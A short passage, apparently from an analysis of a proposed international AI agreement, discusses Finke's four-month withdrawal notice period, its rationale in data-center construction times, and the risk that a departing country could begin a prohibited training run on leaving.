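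Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a large data center so far took about four months, and he wants members to be able to respond if an outsider begins to catch up. Only about a quarter of the 86 agreements in a study he cites allow such short notice. A country that already owned large data centers could spend those months preparing and begin a prohibited training run the day it left. The other members would have the same four months to decide whether to persuade it to stay, put pressure on it or leave as well.
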